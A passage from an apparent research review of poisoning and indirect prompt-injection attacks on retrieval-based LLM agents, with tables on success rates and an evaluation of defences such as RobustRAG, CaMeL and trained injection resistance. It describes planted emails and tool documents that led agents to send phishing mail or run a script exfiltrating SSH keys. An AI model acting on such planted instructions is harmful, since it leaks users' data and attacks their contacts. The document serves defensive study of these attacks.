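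This is hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG's sharp drop in effectiveness in the tests by Nie and colleagues, since its passages also state a clear answer. Perhaps chunking separated the answer from the question. Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together, so their main comparison can't show which caused the drop.

### Seven attacks on a complete shopping assistant

Yin and colleagues ran the most detailed test of where attacks fail, using a shopping assistant that works in three stages. A retriever finds ten products, a language model reranks them, and the same model reads the top five and recommends three. They used 200 shopping queries with keyword search and 200 with embedding search. For each query, they altered the text of the product originally ranked tenth, which wouldn't have reached the final stage without the attack.

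Earlier studies of such attacks put the altered page directly into the model's context. Yin and colleagues argue that this inflates success rates, because an alteration that persuades the model may also stop the search from finding the page. So they ran each attack twice, first with the original search results frozen and then with a new search over the altered collection.

The table shows averages for the two kinds of search. In TAP and the two versions of CORE, a language model repeatedly revises the text in response to the target's output. The last row shows the average for three attacks that use gradients to choose tokens.

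| Attack | Recommended with frozen search results | In the top ten after a new search | In the top five after reranking | Recommended after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 44% | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| CORE, written as a review | 55% | 92% | 61% | 47% |
| CORE, written as reasoning | 50% | 95% | 68% | 54% |
| TAP | 57% | 88% | 43% | 40% |
| Gradient-based attacks | 2% | 75% | 4% | 1% |

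The seven attacks succeeded on average 30% of the time with frozen results and 23% with a new search. Frozen results therefore inflate success rates on average, but the effect depends on the attack. The fixed instruction's success rate fell by two-thirds with a new search. The gradient-based attacks hardly worked even with frozen results, so the new search can't be the main reason they failed. One version of CORE did slightly better in the complete system. Its text repeats the user's query, which improved its search rank.

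In a separate comparison that held the search results fixed, Yin and colleagues found that the reranker raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because it moved altered pages up the list. Passing on only the top five pages then lowered the rate by 4.6 points. When the reranker is a language model, an instruction in a page can influence it the same way it influences the final model.

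These results are compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that planted texts can reliably reach the top five. Chang and colleagues added a part to get their texts retrieved, whereas none of the seven attacks was designed for retrieval. An altered product page also starts with relevant content that it can lose, while a planted instruction starts with none.

The shopping test has its own limits. Its assistant didn't rewrite queries and used only one model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers chose partly because it is known to be vulnerable. They also note that real shops use ratings, reviews and sales figures, which an attacker can't easily fake.

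### One planted email in a real mailbox

Chang and colleagues tested whether a single email could make an agent act. They used the Enron corpus, a public collection of the American energy company's emails, and picked a user with at least 50 sent and received messages. A language model wrote ten questions this user might ask, such as a request to summarise how a deal is completed. For each question, the researchers planted one email among the genuine ones, several of which were often also relevant to the question.

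The tests used two set-ups. In the first, a single agent could search the emails, send messages, look up contacts and run Python code. In the second, Magentic-One, one agent planned the task and passed parts of it to others, including separate agents for searching emails, writing code and running it.

The table gives success rates over all runs, first for GPT-4o and then for GPT-4o mini. Each rate comes from ten questions, repeated five times. For the first results column, the researchers put the instruction directly into the agent's context, without a retrieval part. For the other columns, the agent had to find the email, whose retrieval part was a copy of the question, ten optimised tokens, or both.

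| What the attacker wanted | Already in context | Copied question | Optimised tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer | 4%, 0% | 14%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 16%, 4% |
| An email with a phishing link | 77%, 87% | 38%, 51% | 66%, 64% | 84%, 74% |
| An email that also passes on the planted instruction | 1%, 83% | 8%, 46% | 0%, 46% | 18%, 64% |
| A phishing email to every contact | 100%, 44% | 99%, 63% | 92%, 58% | 98%, 84% |
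| Running a harmful script, single agent | 2%, 4% | 2%, 18% | 4%, 26% | 2%, 22% |
| Running a harmful script, several agents | 58%, 54% | 56%, 56% | 72%, 42% | 80%, 36% |

The harmful script was meant to send the attacker the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. With GPT-4o, the script ran in 2% to 4% of single-agent tests and in up to 80% of multi-agent tests.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how a team of agents divides its work. The agent that runs the code sees neither the planted email nor the user's question. It receives a script from what looks like a trusted teammate, so it has little reason to refuse. A single agent sees the script next to the suspicious email and a request that has nothing to do with running code.

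That explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed the payload for the multi-agent tests, so some of the increase may come from a more effective instruction. The new payload followed a template from earlier work on attacking such systems. A fair comparison would use the same payload in both set-ups, or give the agent that runs the code the full conversation and see whether it then refuses.

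### How much did the optimised tokens contribute?

An attacker could have run most of these attacks on this mailbox without the optimised tokens, because a copy of the question was enough to put the planted email in the top five every time in all but two rows. Those two rows cover phishing emails with a self-spreading instruction, and they measure different outcomes of the same test. In that test, the copy put the email in the top five 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o mini, while the tokens did so every time. The tokens are therefore useful when the payload is off-topic.

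Once the email was in the top five, the agent's actions depended far more on the attacker's aim than on the retrieval part. GPT-4o almost always sent phishing emails to every contact but almost never ran the script by itself. Chang and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o is more cautious about obviously harmful text but more willing to complete routine email tasks. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o mini.

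Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In the multi-agent script test, the standard deviation across the five repeats for GPT-4o was 18 percentage points when the instruction was already in context and 16 points with the optimised tokens. The rise from 58% to 72% is smaller than either. With GPT-4o mini, adding the tokens seemed to make the attack less successful, although the email reached the top five every time.

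GPT-4o mini ran the script in 18% of tests when the email included a copied question and in 4% when it had only the instruction. The researchers think higher similarity makes the agent more likely to act on the email, but the model isn't given the similarity score. A likelier reason is that the copied question makes the email look like an answer to what the user asked. If so, the text added for retrieval can affect the model's behaviour as well as the ranking, and a test that puts only the instruction into the context can underestimate how well an attack works. Yin and colleagues found that such tests usually overestimate it. Both errors are possible because the two groups attacked in different ways.

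These tests used only embedding-based search, without keyword search or a reranker. Judging by the results on copied queries, an email that contains both the tokens and the question should do fairly well in a keyword search. A reranker might place it lower because of the odd tokens and the unrelated instruction, or higher because of the question, but these experiments don't show which.

### How often do newer models obey?

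GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its behaviour is a poor guide to current agents. Attack success rates on newer models vary widely between tests. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna acted on poisoned memories about 23% of the time, while one misleading tool description worked 78% of the time on GPT-5.4.

Thornton compared five models under the same conditions, with five genuine documents and two planted ones in the context. The planted documents gave dangerous advice on a security question, and a model failed if it repeated that advice. GPT-5.3 failed in 46.7% of cases and Llama 4 in 93.3%. With only 15 cases per model, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 25% to 70% for GPT-5.3 and from 70% to 99% for Llama 4. Repeating planted advice is closer to knowledge poisoning than to obeying a command, so the rates don't show how often these models would send an email or run a script for an attacker.

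There is therefore no single obedience rate to put into the formula for end-to-end success. The range still matters. If a planted text reaches the model for 67% of queries, as it did in *SilentRetrieval* with hybrid search and reranking, and the model acts on it 23% of the time, the attack succeeds for about 15% of queries. If the model acts on it 2% of the time, the rate falls to about 1.3%. Even that may be enough for an attacker who wants login keys and has to succeed only once. (These figures come from different systems, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

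### Agents that search without embeddings

Some agents don't use embeddings. A coding agent may search a folder of files for an exact word, and a research agent may send its request to a web search engine. Optimising tokens to shift an embedding is the most laborious part of the attacks that rely on it, and it doesn't help against an exact word search.

Poisoned texts may not need embedding search to be retrieved. In the SciFact stress test, keyword search alone returned at least one of five texts containing the copied query for every query. On NFCorpus, it did so for 88% of queries. Yin and colleagues also found that the choice between keyword and embedding search mostly made little difference to their attacks. In a folder of code, a search for a function's name may return every file that contains it, without ranking them, so an attacker who can guess the name only needs to include it. The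 harder part is guessing what the agent will search for, especially if it changes its search terms as it works.

A web search engine is a stronger obstacle if it ranks pages by reputation or popularity as well as by their text. A new page could match the query perfectly and still rank below established sites. Reputation and popularity depend on other people's behaviour, so they are harder to fake than text. They help less with obscure questions, for which few established pages exist.

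### A case outside the laboratory

Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 vulnerability that became public in 2025, as evidence that indirect prompt injection works in real products. An attacker could use a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user. If the user didn't have to open the email or ask about it, the assistant's own search presumably retrieved it. EchoLeak therefore suggests that a stranger's email could be both retrieved and obeyed in a widely used product. A single vulnerability can't show how often an ordinary question would retrieve such an email, or how often the assistant would then obey it.

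## Which defences work, and at which step?

Poisoned text has to complete four steps to do harm. It has to enter a collection that the agent reads, the retriever has to select it, the model has to rely on its claims or follow its instructions, and the agent has to be able to carry out the resulting action. Blocking any one step completely would prevent the harm, but most published defences only reduce the attacker's chances at one step.

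Combining partial defences can stop more attacks, but the defences are rarely independent. Three independent defences that each stopped half of all attacks would let one in eight through. More get through when the same passage can defeat all three. A well-written passage on the subject of the user's question gets past a filter for odd text, survives a rewording of the question and contains no command for the model to ignore, largely because it resembles legitimate content.

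### Did the attacker know about the defence?

Many researchers test a new defence against attacks that others designed before it existed. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, warn that testing with a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and that stronger adaptive attacks have overturned the claims made for many earlier defences.

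*Hidden in Memory* shows how much less effective a defence can be once the attacker adapts to it. The researchers used an automatic procedure to refine the instructions that tell an assistant how to treat suspicious documents. With the refined instructions, the assistant stored the poisoned memory in 6.2% of tests on Kimi K2.6 and 0.4% on DeepSeek V4 under the original attack. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the rates rose to 64.6% and 21.8%. These figures cover attacks on what the model says, not on the actions it takes.

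An adaptive test can miss a better attack, so a low attack success rate doesn't prove that a defence is secure. Only a mathematical guarantee covers untried attacks, and very few of these defences have one.

False alarms matter too, because planted passages are rare. Suppose a collection has 2.7 million genuine passages and five planted ones. A filter that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine passages would also remove 27,000 genuine ones.

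### Controlling what enters memory

The simplest defence is to stop outsiders from writing to the collection. AgentPoison, for example, works only if the attacker can insert entries directly into the agent's memory. MINJA works only if users share a memory, so giving each user a separate one would block it. However, the agent could then no longer learn from one user's tasks when working for another. Neither measure helps with a mailbox or the web, which are useful because strangers can write to them.

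An agent can record where each text came from and who could have changed it. This lets the software treat a rule from the user differently from a rule in an email attachment. The agent has to keep this record when it summarises, because if it merges both rules into one note, it may no longer be clear which one came from a stranger.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* argues that defenders should check memories when the agent writes them. In its tests, existing prompt-injection defences failed against poisoned entries that looked like ordinary facts, policies or past experiences, because the entries contained no explicit command to store anything. The paper recommends narrow rules about what the agent may store, changes to the memory's design, and monitoring after each write. The monitor would compare each entry with what the agent is allowed to do and whom it may contact. A stored rule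 to add an unknown account to every calendar event should fail this check, even if its wording is harmless. The tests covered only one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

Sunil and colleagues tried two defences. The first used several signals to score how far the agent should trust each memory. The second also used trust when retrieving memories, gave older entries less weight and filtered out suspicious patterns. The threshold was hard to choose, because a strict one blocked every entry, which protected the agent but left it without a memory, while a loose one let subtle attacks through.

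Another option is to repair the memory after an attack. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) describes DREAM, which does this without extra training. It applies small disturbances to reveal memories that behave abnormally, then suppresses the suspicious ones and reinforces the rest. The researchers report that it cut the success of backdoor attacks by over 95% while the agent stayed useful for normal tasks. If that is a relative reduction, a 60% success rate would fall below 3%. For injection attacks, they claim only that DREAM is competitive with other defences. All these results come from DREAM's own developers.

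Defences designed for agent memories are still scarce. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, published in July 2026, reports that most of them target attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA. It found no earlier defence against poisoning through untrusted tool inputs that had been tested on state-of-the-art agents. Tool inputs are the more realistic route for an outsider, so the best-tested defences may not address the most likely attack.

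### Vetting tools before an agent sees them

A marketplace can inspect a tool before publishing it, but the tool's description may reveal very little. Shi and colleagues tried known-answer detection on ToolHijacker's tool documents. This method puts a simple instruction before a text and checks whether a model still follows it. If the model doesn't, the text presumably contains a competing instruction.

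The method missed every malicious document that Shi and colleagues planted in both libraries, from both versions of the attack. It also raised almost no false alarms, so the problem wasn't a badly chosen threshold. They explain that the method looks for instructions unrelated to the task, and the planted descriptions contain none.

To find harmful code behind an honest-looking description, a marketplace has to run the tool and watch what it does. Researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills this way.

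### Filtering out odd text

Optimised tokens often read like nonsense, so a filter can look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of AgentPoison's coherence loss. Random tokens have a higher perplexity than fluent text.

Chang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a language model finds a text, for 100 of their planted texts and 100 genuine ones from the financial collection FiQA. The planted texts averaged 154.1 and the genuine ones 46.6. That difference looks large enough for a filter to use, but averages don't show how many genuine texts it would reject. An attacker who knew about the filter brought the planted texts down to 14.4. That is unusually low, so a filter that also flagged very predictable text might catch them, but the researchers didn't test one.

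PoisonedRAG's texts are harder to filter because they consist mostly of ordinary prose. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. The HotFlip versions were only slightly easier to detect. (Zou and colleagues say they calculated perplexity with OpenAI's cl100k_base, but that is a tokenizer, which splits text and assigns no probabilities, so it isn't clear what they measured.)

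Shi and colleagues set their threshold so that about 1% of genuine tool documents would exceed it. They also tried a windowed version, which flags a document if any short stretch of it has high perplexity. The table converts their percentages into numbers of documents.

| Filter and library | Gradient-free documents caught | Gradient-based documents caught | Genuine documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
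| Whole text, MetaTool | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 199 |
| Whole text, ToolBench | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | About 82 of 9,650 |
| Windowed, MetaTool | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 199 |
| Windowed, ToolBench | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | About 289 of 9,650 |

The detection rates are very rough because each test had only seven planted documents. But on ToolBench, a reviewer would have to check about 290 genuine tools to find two malicious ones, and would find none from the gradient-free version.

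For AgentPoison, the filter has to examine the user's query, because the trigger appears there. Chen and colleagues tested such a filter on two agents. On the driving agent, it cut the final-effect rate of GCG's trigger to 5%, from 37–38% without a defence on GPT-3.5, but it cut AgentPoison's rate only to 47%, from 57–60%. On the question-answering agent, AgentPoison's rate was 61% with the filter and 59–71% without a defence, but that measure also counts ordinary wrong answers.

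### Rewording the question

A defender can have a model reword each question before the search, so that poisoned text written for the original wording matches the new wording less well. This adds a model call, and the new wording may lose a detail the user cared about.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five new versions of each question. The table shows how often the system then gave the attacker's answer, with five texts planted for each original question.

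| PoisonedRAG version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question, no defence | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Copied question, reworded query | 87% | 93% | 79% |
| HotFlip prefix, no defence | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| HotFlip prefix, reworded query | 93% | 86% | 81% |

The planted texts also contain a passage about the question's subject, which presumably keeps them relevant however the user words the question. Rewording helped about as little against AgentPoison, whose final effect still occurred in 50% of tests on the driving agent and 62% on the question-answering agent.

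Chang and colleagues measured only retrieval, on their 11 collections. After rewording, the planted text still reached the top five for more than 90% of queries on eight of them. The clearest drop was on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical research papers, where the rate was 44%, compared with about 88% in their main tests. They also describe the drop on MS MARCO as one of the larger ones, but the rate there fell only from 69.8% to 67.9%. When the attacker adapted, the attack did at least as well on every collection as without the defence, and reached 79.1% on MS MARCO.

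### Masking tokens

A defender could also hide some of each document's tokens from the embedding model, hoping to remove the ones the attacker optimised. When Chang and colleagues masked ten random tokens per document on FiQA, the planted texts still reached the top five every time.

Masking exactly the attacker's tokens did lower the retrieval rate. It had about the same effect as giving the attacker fewer tokens. In the paper's other tests on FiQA, retrieval parts of ten, five and three tokens succeeded 98%, 73% and 32% of the time. But a defender who knew which tokens to mask could delete the document instead. The tokens are hard to identify because they can be anywhere in the text and are often ordinary words, such as "business".

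### Looking for groups and outliers

Zou and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates did not change PoisonedRAG's success rates. The attack plants five texts per question, but a language model writes each one separately, so the texts differ.

A looser check could group texts with similar embeddings. The five texts in PoisonedRAG's basic version all start with the same question and support the same answer, so their embeddings should be close together. But genuine reports of one event also have similar embeddings, and removing them would hurt the system most on well-covered subjects. The check also finds nothing if the attacker plants only one text, as in CorruptRAG.

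AgentPoison may be easier to detect by searching for outliers, because it is designed to move queries and planted entries into an empty region of the embedding space. A small, tight group far from everything else is suspicious, but it could also be a set of genuine, unusual cases, which may be the most important entries in a medical memory. Chen and colleagues didn't test this defence.

Retrieving more texts dilutes the planted ones. When Zou and colleagues raised the number retrieved from five to 50, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41% when the planted texts began with a copy of the question and 43% when they began with a HotFlip prefix. The attack succeeded that often even though planted texts made up only about a tenth of what the model read. Retrieving 50 texts also means the model has to process ten times as much text for every question.

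Checking whether retrieved texts are relevant to the question helps less. Zou and colleagues tested two systems that do this, Self-RAG and CRAG, and the attack still succeeded 70% to 87% of the time, presumably because a false passage about the right subject is still relevant.

### RobustRAG: reading the texts separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, is designed on the assumption that the search has already returned some planted texts. An ordinary system puts all the retrieved texts into one context, where one text can include an instruction to distrust the others. RobustRAG instead has the model answer the question separately from each text or small group of texts, so a planted text can corrupt only the answer from its own group. It then combines the answers.

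The method comes with a proof, called a certificate, that up to k′ planted texts cannot lower the answer's quality below a stated level. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, writes anything in those texts and chooses where they rank.

The proof is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question with one vote per text. Suppose the retriever returns five texts (k = 5) and the attacker plants one (k′ = 1). The planted text displaces the lowest-ranked genuine one, leaving four. If those four produce three votes for answer A and one for B, the attacker can add only one vote for B, so A still wins 3 to 2 whatever the planted text contains. If the genuine votes were 2 to 1 with one abstention, the attacker could force a tie, and the certificate would fail.

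The general condition is:

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > k′

Only k − k′ genuine texts remain, so the lead can't be larger than k − k′. A certificate is therefore possible only if k − k′ > k′, which means k > 2k′.

| Planted texts among five | Genuine texts left | Lead needed | Can a certificate exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | At least 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | At least 3 | Only if all three agree |
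| 3 | 2 | At least 4 | No |

RobustRAG can't protect against PoisonedRAG when most or all of the top five retrieved texts are planted, because false votes then outnumber true ones and counting votes helps the attacker. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a person could not find the right answer from such texts alone.

### Certifying answers in free text

Most answers are free text, and "the finance desk" and "send it to the finance desk" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops those that appear in few. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the retrieved texts.

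Suppose an assistant retrieves three messages about where to send expense forms, one of them fake, and keeps only keywords that appear in at least two messages. Both genuine messages mention the finance desk, and one adds that it is on the second floor. The fake message says to use the annex. The assistant will always keep "finance desk", which appears in both genuine messages, and drop "annex", which appears only in the fake one. "Second floor" appears in just one genuine message, so the attacker can get it kept by repeating it in the fake message.

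That leaves two possible sets of keywords, with and without "second floor". To certify the result, the defender runs the model on both sets and checks that each answer is right. The number of sets doubles with each keyword the attacker can influence, so Xiang and colleagues count certification as failed when there are more than 15.

Keywords lose too much information for long answers, so a second version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions word by word. The model reads each retrieved text separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. A planted text can add at most 1 to any word's total. If no word has a clear lead, RobustRAG uses the word the model would have chosen without any retrieved text.

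### What RobustRAG achieved and what it costs

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, mostly with one planted text among ten. Without an attack, it answered 71% of RealtimeQA's questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. They could certify 38% of the answers on RealtimeQA. RobustRAG cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and indirect prompt injection from over 90% to about 10%.

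The 38% is a lower bound. The proof failed for the other answers, but a real attack on them would not necessarily succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that many questions in Natural Questions have too few genuine texts that contain the answer.

The certificate is also for evaluating a system in advance, not for detecting attacks during live use. Calculating it requires the right answer and a set of texts known to be genuine, and an operator has neither for a new question.

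If RobustRAG handles ten texts separately, it has to generate an answer for each and then a final one, although the first ten can run in parallel. It also can't combine clues from different texts. Putting the texts in larger groups reduces both problems but weakens the protection. Ten texts in pairs give only five votes, and one planted text spoils its pair's vote.

The method is hard to apply to tool selection. Several genuine documents may confirm the same fact, but each tool document describes its own tool, so there are no independent votes to count.

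### Looking for signs inside the model

In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) try to recognise a poisoned answer from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. They record the activations for the last token of the input, just before the model starts its answer. A small neural network, trained to place similar cases close together, compares these activations with 100 labelled examples and assigns the label of the nearest one.

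RevPRAG detected between 97.0% and 99.9% of poisoned answers across three collections and five models. It wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 7.0% of correct answers, with the highest rates on HotpotQA. It worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned. The check took about two milliseconds and did not change the answers.

Those rates are less impressive when attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 98 poisoned ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right.

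RevPRAG needs the model's activations, which are available to the provider of a commercial model but not to its customers. A classifier that used only the retrieved texts came fairly close to RevPRAG's performance, with detection rates of 95% to 98% and false alarm rates of 2% to 7% on Llama 3 8B.

For RevPRAG, Tan and colleagues labelled only two kinds of answer, correct ones and ones that matched the attacker's target. Ordinary mistakes fit neither label, so the results don't show whether RevPRAG detects poisoning or just wrong answers. The models were also small and are now old. The researchers acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the published code, but they report no test against attackers who do.

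*Hidden in Memory* offers some separate support for the approach. It trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to recognise documents designed to poison an assistant's memory. With as few as 125 training documents, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95, meaning they ranked a random poisoned document above a random clean one more than 95% of the time. This is a clear signal, but AUROC doesn't measure the false-alarm rate at a useful threshold.

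### Telling the model to distrust what it reads

A developer can also try to make the model resist planted commands. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes four ways to do this without changing the model. The developer can show the model examples of injections, have a second model reword the retrieved text, or add a warning at the end of the prompt. The fourth way, called spotlighting, is to insert markers throughout the retrieved text and tell the model not to trust instructions between them.

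The warning tested on Gemini told the model not to reveal the user's private information. This could interfere with normal use, because a user may want the assistant to share such information with someone they trust. Rewording can weaken an injection that relies on exact phrasing, but if the text contains a false address, a faithful rewording will keep it.

StruQ and SecAlign, both from 2024, train the model instead. StruQ separates the input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow only instructions in the prompt. SecAlign uses inputs that contain injections, each paired with a secure and an insecure response, and trains the model to prefer the secure one. According to Shi and colleagues, SecAlign reduced the success of injections to nearly zero in earlier work without harming the model's abilities.

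Neither did much against ToolHijacker. The table shows how often the models that StruQ's and SecAlign's developers had trained chose the planted tool.

| Defence | Library | Gradient-free attack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | MetaTool | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| StruQ | ToolBench | 92.7% | 95.1% |
| SecAlign | MetaTool | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| SecAlign | ToolBench | 90.4% | 87.4% |

As before, the planted document nearly always reached the shortlist. Shi and colleagues don't describe adapting their attack to the defences, so an attacker who did adapt might succeed more often.

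Their explanation is that the descriptions contain no obvious foreign instruction. Both defences teach a model to keep to the user's task and ignore commands that would divert it. Here the task is to choose a tool, and the planted description is about that choice. The model also has to read the descriptions to compare the tools, so it can't ignore the planted one entirely.

If the texts in this test contained commands, as Dai and colleagues found theirs did, the training may have taught the models to resist unrelated commands but not commands about the decision they were making. Either way, resisting ordinary injections is weak evidence that a model will choose tools safely.

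### Measuring whether tool selection is safe

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) offers a way to test such defences more rigorously. Its method, LLMCert-T, treats the whole selection process as a black box and runs many trials. Each trial can last several rounds and ends in success or failure under a safety rule fixed in advance. A statistical formula then uses the results to give bounds on the true success rate. For example, 10 successes in 100 trials would give a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%.

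This certificate is weaker than RobustRAG's because it covers only the kinds of attack the testers sample. But it can show whether a defence made a measurable difference. In one test, the researchers added useless tools whose names suggested an official or newer version, and the upper bound on safe selection was only 20%. Even when they forced the retriever to include a suitable tool, the bound stayed below 50%. They conclude that the remaining failures come from the model's choice, so improving the retriever alone wouldn't fix them.

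### Limiting what a planted text can cause

The last chance to stop an attack is after the model has decided on an action but before that action takes effect. A defence at this step can be designed for the case where the retriever has picked the poisoned text and the model has obeyed it.

Limiting an agent's permissions is the simplest example. If a health-records agent can only read the database, no set of poisoned examples can make it delete a patient's data. If the computer that runs an agent's code holds no login keys, a planted script can't steal any. These limits matter most for teams of agents, because the agent that runs the code may never see the email the script came from. The drawback is that the agent also can't delete records or use login keys when its user wants it to.

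CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the limits depend on the task by separating control from data. One model writes a short program to carry out the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values for the program to use. The untrusted text can therefore affect those values but not add steps to the program.

Suppose the employee asks how to claim back travel costs. The program searches the mailbox, has the second model extract the procedure and shows it to the employee. A planted email may contain an instruction to forward all correspondence, and the second model may try to follow it, but the program has no step that sends anything, so the attack would fail even if the retrieval rate and the conditional success rate were both 100%.

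If the employee asks the assistant to send the form to the address given in the instructions, the program has to email an address that comes from retrieved text. To handle such cases, CaMeL tracks where each value came from, and a policy can block the step or ask the user first. The protection depends on how good that policy is. The design also works poorly for some tasks. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a certain email requests, the first model can't write a complete program without knowing what the email says.

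None of this ensures that the values are true, so the fake notice with the wrong address would still work. Defenders have to stop knowledge poisoning earlier, by controlling the sources or comparing several of them.

CaMeL's first model can also be led to choose a bad tool, because it has to know which tools exist before it can write the program. If it reads tool descriptions from an open marketplace, or uses past tasks from a poisoned memory as examples, the attacker's text reaches the model that the design is meant to protect. CaMeL's separation therefore helps only if the developer vets tool documents and memories first or treats them as untrusted too.

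*Think Twice Before You Act* addresses part of this gap with Tool-Guard, a defence against descriptions of minor tools that lead an agent to misuse a more powerful one. Tool-Guard checks each call before it runs. If a call looks suspicious, it divides the tools into separate groups and has the agent plan again, so that one tool's description can't influence the use of another. On two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and ASB, it made attack success negligible and kept the agent useful, but used 1.5 times as many tokens. The researchers report that it also withstood adaptive versions of the attack that they designed themselves. Separating the tools might not stop ToolHijacker, in which the malicious tool's description promotes that tool, and the tool is a plausible choice for the task.

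Asking the user to confirm an action can catch some of the remaining attacks. Most people would notice a request to email every contact about a survey they had never heard of. They are less likely to notice one wrong address in an email they had asked the agent to send, especially if they approve dozens of requests a day. Showing where the address came from would help, but if the planted notice is the only message that gives an address, the user has nothing to compare it with.
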